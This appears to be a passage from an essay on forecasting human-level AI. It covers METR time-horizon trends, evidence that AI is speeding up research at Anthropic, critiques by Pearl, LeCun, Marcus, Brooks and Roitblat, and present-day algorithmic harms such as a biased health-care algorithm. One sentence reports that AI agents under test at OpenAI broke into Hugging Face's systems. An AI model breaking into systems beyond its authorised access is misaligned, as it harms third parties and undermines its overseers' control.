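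Even if the law held indefinitely, it would not give a date for human-level AI, because the formula has no term for abilities. A model could lower its loss by memorising more names or by reasoning better, and the total loss would not show which. A low loss, like a good score on ordinary test data, is also weak evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in compute could make abilities grow linearly, exponentially, or somewhere in between.

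### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose name is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures abilities more directly. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

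P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

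GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their own mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These abilities are more relevant to handling new problems than the ability to predict the next word is.

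METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates are around four months. The table shows when each rate would bring the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours, a working month, which takes 3.8 doublings. The last two columns start from 5.3 and 66 hours, the ends of METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

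| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | April 2027 | June 2026 |
| Four months | May 2027 | October 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2028 | October 2026 |

The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon in February matters about as much as the choice of trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks, so its test could not have confirmed a horizon of a month.

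Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, Opus 4.6 had made her guess look much too low, though she did not take the model's 12-hour figure literally.

An employer would want a success rate far above 50 percent from someone working alone for a month. The chance of success also varies between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were which could rely on it for some of them. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model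 from early 2026, was about four hours. A working month is 5.4 doublings from there, which would move the three dates to between mid-2027 at the fastest rate and early 2029 at the slowest.

Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is as hard as the one before. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the 89-day doubling time, which is measured from 2024, may overstate how fast models will improve on longer tasks. The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models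 were mostly the same.

METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and nearly all are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points to METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: no other agents to work with or against, few limits on resources, and little penalty for mistakes. He also objects that the people whose times set the scale were few and unrepresentative. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

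Witkin goes too far, because a rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of work is real progress whatever the exact figures. But data on work inside the laboratories support his complaint about realism. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI completes their own staff's tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, he estimates a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizon expected at OpenAI from its models' benchmark scores is 33 times longer.

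Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how people time the work. METR's contractors are new to each task, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so a job that takes a specialist 16 minutes might take a contractor more than two hours. Adjusting for that would still leave a gap of about threefold. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, even the full gap would delay progress on real work by only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. Even at four months a doubling, an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes would not reach a working month until late 2029.

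METR has since extended its tests to include more open-ended tasks, and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

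### AI research with the help of AI

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the last. This is Bostrom's feedback loop, and the laboratories say it has begun in a modest form. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier.

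In November 2026, METR published an outside check based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its central finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this share very uncertain and put the overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

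METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, partly because making one person more productive may not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose, for example, that half the time on a research project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. The project would then take 54 percent of its old time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), so research would go less than twice as fast.

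Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is two years of progress in one. In an August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He also quotes Cotra, who judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR had data on newer, unreleased models, which explains some of the difference. METR also concluded that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,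 research group says*.

METR's estimate is the best evidence that the feedback loop has started, because its investigators saw internal data and Anthropic did not pay them. But outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. This does not contradict METR outright, because spending buys more than training compute, but the more spending explains, the less of the acceleration can be attributed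 to AI.

METR also tested directly how well models do research for a given amount of money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per attempt. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports, GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. Models were better value than a person only up to a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. This suggests that AI at the time was useful for small improvements but poor value for larger ones. However, the test covers a single problem that people had already optimised heavily, and both successful models are older than the internal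 ones METR studied at Anthropic.

Whether the loop speeds up further depends on what Bostrom called recalcitrance. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and was not confident. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He summarised METR's view as being that the pace could increase further by default, although AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

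Those contributions may be the hardest for current methods to learn. Reinforcement learning has achieved much of what Kurzweil and Hassabis hoped for in coding and mathematics, because a program can check the answers and models can practise at enormous scale. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If that weakness lasts, AI will make experiments faster and cheaper, but people will still have to decide which ones are worth running.

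## The case that machine learning still lacks something essential

Extending a trend gives a date for human-level AI only if more of the same progress is enough to reach it. Several well-known researchers think human-level AI needs an ability that current systems lack and that more data and computing power will not supply, though they disagree about which ability that is. Most of them were already making the case by 2018 or 2019, so some of their claims can now be checked against what has happened since.

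### Cause and effect

In *Architects of Intelligence*, Pearl told Ford that deep learning is "curve fitting", meaning that a neural network fits a very complicated function to data points. He meant this as a description, not an insult. He distinguished three levels of thinking: seeing, intervening and imagining. Seeing is enough to tell which patients tend to recover. Intervening means predicting what would happen if doctors gave everyone a certain drug. Imagining means working out whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl held that a system that only fits data cannot reach the second or third level, and he regarded this as a matter of theory rather than opinion.

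Suppose 2,000 patients can choose whether to take a drug that has no effect. Half have a mild illness, from which 90 percent recover, and half have a severe one, from which 30 percent recover. Of the mild cases, 80 percent take the drug, compared with only 20 percent of the severe ones.

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 800 | 720 | 200 | 180 |
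| Severe | 200 | 60 | 800 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) |

If all 2,000 patients took the drug, 900 mild cases and 300 severe ones would recover, which is 60 percent, and the result would be the same if nobody took it. Yet the drug appears to raise the recovery rate, because 78 percent of the patients who chose to take it recovered, compared with 42 percent of those who didn't. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | drug) is 0.78 and P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.60. The "do" means that someone gives patients the drug regardless of what they would have chosen.

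Comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe solves the problem if each patient's illness was mild or severe before anyone took the drug. The recovery rates are then the same with the drug and without it. But the table doesn't show when severity was recorded. Suppose instead that chance determined which patients took the drug, that doctors recorded severity a week later, and that the drug works by turning severe cases into mild ones. If 80 percent of those who took it ended up mild, against 20 percent of the rest, every number in the table would be the same, yet giving the drug to everyone would produce a recovery rate of 78 percent. Even millions of such records would not be enough for a program to determine which account was true.

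A trial in which doctors tossed a coin for each patient would show which story is true. Both groups would recover at 60 percent in the first story, and at 78 and 42 percent in the second. But a trial does not answer every question at the third level. Equal recovery rates could mean that the drug does nothing, or that it cures some patients and stops the same number of others from recovering.

Pearl concluded that a learner needs causal assumptions before it can draw causal conclusions, and some built-in template for storing and revising them. His example was malaria, which people once blamed on bad air and now blame on mosquitoes. The difference matters because someone who believes the first theory will take a breathing mask to the swamp instead of a net. He also thought that causal structure makes a model modular, so that users can see why it gave an answer and change one part when conditions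 change. This is why he complained about opaque learning machines in his essay for *Possible Minds*.

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that causal models had accomplished and that he considered beyond the machine learning of the time. The same year, Pearl and Mackenzie, co-authors of *The Book of Why*, predicted a "mini-revolution" once researchers combined data with causal reasoning. They expected systems that could plan actions they had never seen, apply what they had learned to new situations, and explain themselves in terms of cause and effect.

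ChatGPT later answered some of Pearl's own questions, though it had no explicit causal model. One was whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on their captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. Records of executions can't help, because both soldiers fire in all of them. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, reports that ChatGPT was off topic at first but, after some prompting, gave what Pearl called an A+ answer: the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl said he'd had to reconsider his proof. He had not allowed for training data made up of text, in which people have already written down what causes what. In the drug example, a language model might have read the report of the trial.

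A LessWrong post, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, welcomed this as a point its author had already been making. According to the post, a learner can learn about causes from text that describes them, from its own actions, or from records of what other people knew, decided and did, and what happened next. Those records are the weakest source. Unless they show why people acted as they did, the learner has the same problem as with the drug table.

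Acting is a better source, and reinforcement learning systems do act. Pearl placed them at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a chess program can discover that one move wins more often than another, but can infer nothing about a move it has never tried or about the effect of combining two actions. Taken literally, that is too strong. Games of Go regularly reach positions that nobody has played before, and AlphaGo Zero still chose good moves in them. However, it had the rules of Go, so it could work out exactly how each move would change the board. No such rules specify the effects of the actions Pearl mentioned to Ford, such as banning cigarettes or raising the minimum wage.

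Pearl's theorem therefore no longer shows that current systems cannot reason about causes, but he still doubts that they do it properly. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no structure in which to put new knowledge, so someone who had coaxed it through the firing squad example would have to start from scratch with a question about inoculations, even if the causal structure were the same. His claim concerns how well one product generalised in 2023, and anyone can test it on a newer one by changing the story and keeping the causal structure. Pearl has not given up his broader view, and in January 2026 he discussed why language models "won't spawn AGI" with the podcaster Sam Harris in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026).

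### Learning from a few examples

Pearl told Ford that children learn causes by "playful manipulation". Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who studies a closely related subject, suggests in her essay for Brockman, "AIs versus Four-Year-Olds", that programmers could get useful hints from watching children. In one well-known kind of experiment from her field, a box lights up when certain blocks are placed on it, and preschool children work out which blocks matter after a few demonstrations. Developers train language models on trillions of words, thousands of times more than any child hears.

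Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and another of Ford's interviewees, has tried to build the missing ability. In 2015 he and two colleagues presented a program that learned handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, each from a single example. It treated a character as a short set of instructions for moving a pen, and searched for the instructions most likely to have produced the drawing. It then recognised the same character in someone else's handwriting slightly more accurately than people did. Its advantage came from a built-in assumption that characters consist of strokes. More generally, Tenenbaum thinks people learn quickly because they already have rich models of how things come about, so one example can rule out most of the alternatives.

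If that is right, networks without such models should need huge amounts of data and cope badly with anything new. The first prediction has held up. The second looks weaker, because language models since GPT-3, in 2020, have learned many simple tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Critics can reply that this quick learning comes only after very slow learning in training, and that the new task may resemble thousands in the training data. But people don't start from nothing either. If evolution gave children the template that Pearl describes, counting only the words a child hears leaves out the information the child inherited.

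A clearer difference is that a child who has learned how the box works still knows it the next day. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that a language model on its own has no memory it can update except the text currently in front of it. He thinks a coherent conversational agent would need some memory of past episodes and probably continuous updating of the model itself, and that work on both has some way to go.

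Gopnik now compares large models to writing, print and libraries, as technologies for passing on what other people have found out. Pearl similarly likens ChatGPT to a pupil who cannot experiment and whose teachers learned everything from books.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks machines lack a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of different actions the machine could take. A system with a good world model could test plans internally before acting, which would put it on Pearl's second level. LeCun considers text a poor source for such a model because people seldom write down what toddlers know, such as that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

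Video contains far more of this knowledge, but it is hard to learn from. A program that has to predict the next frames exactly cannot determine whether a car at a junction will turn left or right, so its safest guess is a blur between the two. LeCun proposes having the program predict a summary of the scene instead, which would keep the car's position and direction but leave out details such as the movement of leaves.

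On this view, language models should do well at work that people have documented in writing and badly at physical tasks. That is roughly what has happened so far. Progress in coding has been fast, while household robots have hardly advanced. But the same pattern would appear if robots had adequate world models and lacked only good hands, so it doesn't favour LeCun's explanation over that one. LeCun acted on his view at the end of 2025, when he left Meta to start a company that builds world models.

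Brooks agrees that world models could be useful, but he finds the current enthusiasm muddled because everyone defines the term to suit themselves. He is particularly scornful of plans to have software agents learn a world model by playing video games. Programmers have already written a geometric model of the world and a simple physics engine into the game, so he thinks it would be easier to read the source code.

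### Symbols and abstraction

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. One of his early examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which always end in 0. It learns to copy numbers such as 0110 and 1010. A person who saw these examples would infer that the output always matches the input, and would answer 1111 when given 1111. The network will tend to answer 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training, so training never adjusted its weights to output a 1 there.

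A conventional program avoids this mistake by using a variable. Its rule is to output *x*, whatever *x* is, and the rule works just as well for numbers the programmer never considered. Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with symbols of this kind. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he also argued for specialised parts, because the mind "is not one thing". His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, which does one job extremely well. He suggested that AGI might not be the right goal at the moment.

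Marcus predicted that scaling would not cure these failures and that its benefits would fade. In the keynote he cited two disappointing releases, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, along with mistakes such as mislabelled elephants and pictures with five hands instead of three. The mistakes are real, but the claim about scaling has held up less well. The time horizons that METR measured kept growing quickly after GPT-5. Some of that growth came from reinforcement learning and better tools rather than larger models, so Marcus could still be right about scaling in the narrow sense, but that would not mean progress had stalled.

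When a current model needs an exact calculation, it can write a short program and run it, and both sides can also claim this as support. Marcus can fairly say that symbolic software is doing what the network did badly. His opponents can answer that the network wrote the program, so nobody had to build symbols into it. They now disagree about whether symbols need to be inside the model or can be left to the programs it writes, which matters most for problems that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

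Marcus also drew support from Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer, who has praised Marcus's long campaign against language models. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods relying on large amounts of computing eventually outperform others. His praise shows that doubts about language models extend beyond the old critics of neural networks, but it does not mean that he supports symbolic methods.

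Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, says that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubts that many people would publicly disagree. OpenAI has since publicly disagreed, and whether he is right will depend partly on how AGI is defined. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That is a good record, but he chose and scored the predictions himself.

### Bodies and slow engineering

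Brooks has worked in AI for 50 years, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes. His argument begins with a distinction he drew in 1991 between situated and embodied robots. A situated robot deals directly with the world around it rather than with an abstract description of it. An embodied robot has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A talking robot face that responds to someone's tone of voice is situated, but hardly embodied, because it has no physical contact with anything.

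A robot that looks after a frail person has to notice that the person is about to fall, take their weight without knocking them over, and keep a heavy door from slamming. Brooks thinks companies now train humanoid robots in ways that ignore forces and inertia, which turns the robots into "just apps with legs and arms". Much of this training relies on visual data, and a video of a hand opening a jar does not show how hard the fingers press. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

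Biology offers some support for giving the body such importance. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes the "moving hypothesis", according to which brains evolved because animals had begun to move and explore. But the review also reports that the brains of birds and mammals, which have evolved separately for 340 million years and look very different, support similar kinds of learning and decision-making. If evolution reached similar abilities by different routes, engineers may not have to copy any particular one. And even if brains began with movement, a machine that learns from the writing of embodied humans might not have to begin the same way.

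Brooks also argues that forecasters go wrong by confusing the different speeds at which new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move. Driverless taxis are his main example. Waymo's service looked fully automatic, but it still relied on people during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when its cars encountered thousands of dead traffic lights. The company had designed the cars to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but in some cases they also sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city.

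On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, space travel, and robotics and AI, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, in January 2026, he concluded that they had held up well but that overall he had been slightly too optimistic, although he believes many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. In the summer of 2026 he judged seven more ahead of his next annual review, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which left 19 open. The table gives some of the robotics and AI predictions.

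| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | His verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into obvious patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, judged early |
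| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Correct, judged early |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, on sale no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |

Few forecasters allow this kind of check, but the score somewhat overstates Brooks's foresight. In six of the seven predictions that he judged early, he claimed only that something would not happen before a certain year. Anyone who had answered "not before 2100" to all six would have done equally well. The prediction in the first row is more impressive because it has a latest date as well as an earliest one. Brooks admits, though, that he did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models, and that he once thought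 it might be a combination of neural networks and symbols. He also counts himself right when a technology seems to have arrived but secretly depends on people, a category he calls "hemming and hawing". On the other hand, he relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi to include Waymo's, which made his prediction about taxis in 50 cities easier to refute, and he still expects it to hold.

Deployment isn't always slow, either. Brooks says he completely missed the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches rose by about 38 percent a year for eight years.

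His record is good evidence about robots but much weaker evidence about software, which can reach millions of users without being manufactured. His record therefore matters a great deal for the AI Impacts definition of human-level AI, which includes physical work, but hardly at all for LEAP's definition.

Brooks also complains that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he first used ChatGPT for programming, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist in Apple's software. He acknowledges that coding assistants have since made real progress, but credits this more to specialisation and to the mechanisms companies build around the models to constrain them than to further training. In coding, however, those mechanisms are hard to separate from training, because developers can use a program that tests code both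 to block bad answers and to reward good ones during training.

### Who sets up the problem

The people who write those tests do part of the work, and Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, argues that such contributions go largely unnoticed. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". It lists 17 things that people contribute when a generative model solves a problem, including the training data, the network design, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. It lists only one contribution by the machine, adjusting its parameters, or weights, during training.

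Roitblat's argument relies on the idea of a well-structured problem, which he takes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Such a problem has a known starting point, a fixed set of moves and a definite test of success, as chess does. Many real problems have none of these. Someone who wants to protect Venice from climate change must first decide whether the task is to remove carbon from the air, emit less of it, raise the city or build a flood barrier. Roitblat says that when AI appears to solve a problem like this, a person has usually turned it into a well-structured one first, and that the solution may not fit the original.

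Roitblat gives the example of a 2024 study in which Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers spent a good deal of time developing the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the doctors had no training in writing prompts and only a few minutes to write them. Roitblat concludes that the comparison measured the quality of the prompts.

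Roitblat thinks current methods are least suited to insight problems, where the solver has to see the question in a new way. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. A computer could try one arrangement after another, and would have to start again for a larger board. But each domino covers one black square and one red one, and both missing corners are red. That leaves 32 black squares and only 30 red ones, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same reasoning works for larger chessboards. Roitblat compares seeing the problem this way to looking for a diamond in a dark room and deciding to look for the light switch instead. He says a model can do either, but can't change from one to the other unless its designers built in both. It can repeat insights that people have published, but he predicts that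 it could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knows.

That prediction already looks doubtful. OpenAI's model reportedly solved a problem for a physicist who thought people might never have solved it. R&D World gives only Greg Brockman's version of events, but if it is accurate, the model did more than repeat a published answer. Roitblat could still point out that the physicist chose the problem and could recognise a solution.

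The two lists are also weaker evidence than they seem. "Adjusting parameters" is a single entry, but it covers everything the model learns, much as "changing connections between neurons" would cover a person's entire education. People inherit a great deal too, including the structure of their brains, their language and most of the problems they work on, but they still do the thinking when they solve a problem that a teacher gave them.

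Roitblat's stronger point is that general intelligence should include finding and framing problems, because people do both. The evidence still supports him on this point. When models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful.

He also warns that a system's success on a problem doesn't show how the system solved it. A model can get the same score on a test with a general method as with one that works only on that test. The logic is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who assumes that the method was narrow. Researchers can find out which kind the model used by varying the problems until narrow methods stop working.

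Roitblat thinks general intelligence in machines may be achievable, but only through inventions that nobody has made yet and whose timing is very hard to predict. Until then, he expects the danger to come from the stupidity of AI systems, and from people who misuse them or overestimate what they can do.

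## The case for attending to systems already in use

Many researchers think that unintelligent AI is already causing the trouble Roitblat expects from it. Birhane points out that machine learning affects whether people receive medical care or a mortgage, whether they get or keep a job, and whether immigrants receive aid. None of these systems has general intelligence, and finding out whom they harm doesn't require knowing when AGI will arrive.

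Research on such effects is often called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in algorithmic systems. Birhane writes that these systems often fail and that their failures harm marginalised people most, while the large technology companies and elite universities that build the systems benefit most.

She also argues that nobody can predict complex human behaviour precisely, even in principle. If she is right, better data won't fix a program that tries to predict who will commit a crime, and the remedy is to stop using it. Other researchers have looked for fixes, sometimes successfully.

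### Two kinds of research

People who study systems in use and people who study future advanced AI ask different questions and rely on different evidence.

| | Systems in use | Future advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Whom does this system harm, and how? | Could a far more capable system escape human control? |
| Evidence | Audits of data, records of decisions, effects on people | Theory, forecasts, tests of current models |
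| Who would suffer | Particular groups, often already disadvantaged | Possibly everyone, including people not yet born |
| Remedy | Correct the system, withdraw it or regulate its use | Solve the problem of control, test before release or slow down |

When a system is already in use, evidence of a problem can quickly lead to a remedy. Birhane audited ImageNet and Tiny Images, two large collections of labelled pictures used to train image recognition systems, and found offensive labels, among other problems. The audit led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images.

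Warnings about future AI need a longer chain of reasoning. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, finds the same chain behind two prominent warnings published that year: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then machines whose goals conflict lethally with people's. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a one in eight chance of happening. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and a one in eight chance of extinction would be far too high to ignore. But these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, whereas an auditor can count the people a system has harmed.

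Some researchers also question the goal of building AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that people use the word "intelligence" both to describe behaviour and to praise it, so any definition of AGI includes a judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. One proposed test for AGI asks a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. The computer engineer Steve Wozniak suggested a test that would reward quite different abilities, in which a machine goes into an ordinary American home and makes coffee.

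Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept such judgements but object when companies present them as technical decisions and make them without involving the people whose lives the technology will change. On this view, LEAP's decision to leave physical work out of its definition was partly a choice about which work counts. It was still useful for a survey, because the panellists needed to answer the same question.

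The two kinds of research can overlap, and in 2023 Chan and colleagues urged FATE researchers to anticipate harm from increasingly agent-like systems.

### What Ford and Ng said in 2018

In his introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford sorts the risks of AI, other than job losses, roughly by how soon they might arrive. He says the threat of hacking connected, autonomous systems is already becoming evident, and he describes bias by race or gender as another immediate concern. He then turns to autonomous weapons, which more than 160 AI companies and 2,400 researchers had just pledged never to develop. He ends with the risk of a superintelligent machine escaping control, which he calls a "much more futuristic and speculative danger". Two of these categories overlapped in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI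 models.

Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Ford that people confuse the two kinds of risk because they use the word "AI" for both narrow and general systems. He said that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, had made tremendous progress, and that people wrongly concluded AGI had too. Ng saw no specific progress towards AGI.

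Ng called job losses the biggest ethical problem facing AI, and complained that hype about "evil AI killer robots" distracted leaders from it. He proposed paying unemployed people to study so that they could move into work such as health care, teaching or maintaining wind turbines. When Ford asked about superintelligence, Ng compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. He said he would love to prevent children from dying of pollution there, but found it hard to work on the problem productively because people had not yet landed on the planet.

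The comparison is less convincing than it once was. METR's time horizons make it hard to say that there has been no specific progress, even if AGI is still decades away, and researchers now have capable models on which to test methods of control. Bostrom would add that waiting for superintelligence to arrive is a mistake if preparation takes longer than the warning allows. But Ng's argument about jobs does not depend on the comparison, because people who lose their work need help whether or not superintelligence is close.

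Ng and Birhane both want more attention to present problems, but they disagree about the technology. Ng compares AI to electricity, and when he was interviewed, he ran a company that helped other businesses adopt AI. He thought AI systems might soon be less biased than many people, because a programmer can reduce a program's gender bias by setting a number to zero, which nobody can do to a person. Birhane sees blind trust and too little scrutiny in the field. Someone who accepts that present harms should come first still has to decide whether to improve the systems or use fewer of them.

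### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A well-known case from American health care supports part of Ng's optimism about repairing software. Hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, but places are limited, so many hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. According to slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, this software reaches 70 million patients a year in the United States, and the whole market reaches 150 to 200 million.

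The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict that patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The software automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995.

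This is because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but people with less money may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may also contribute. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

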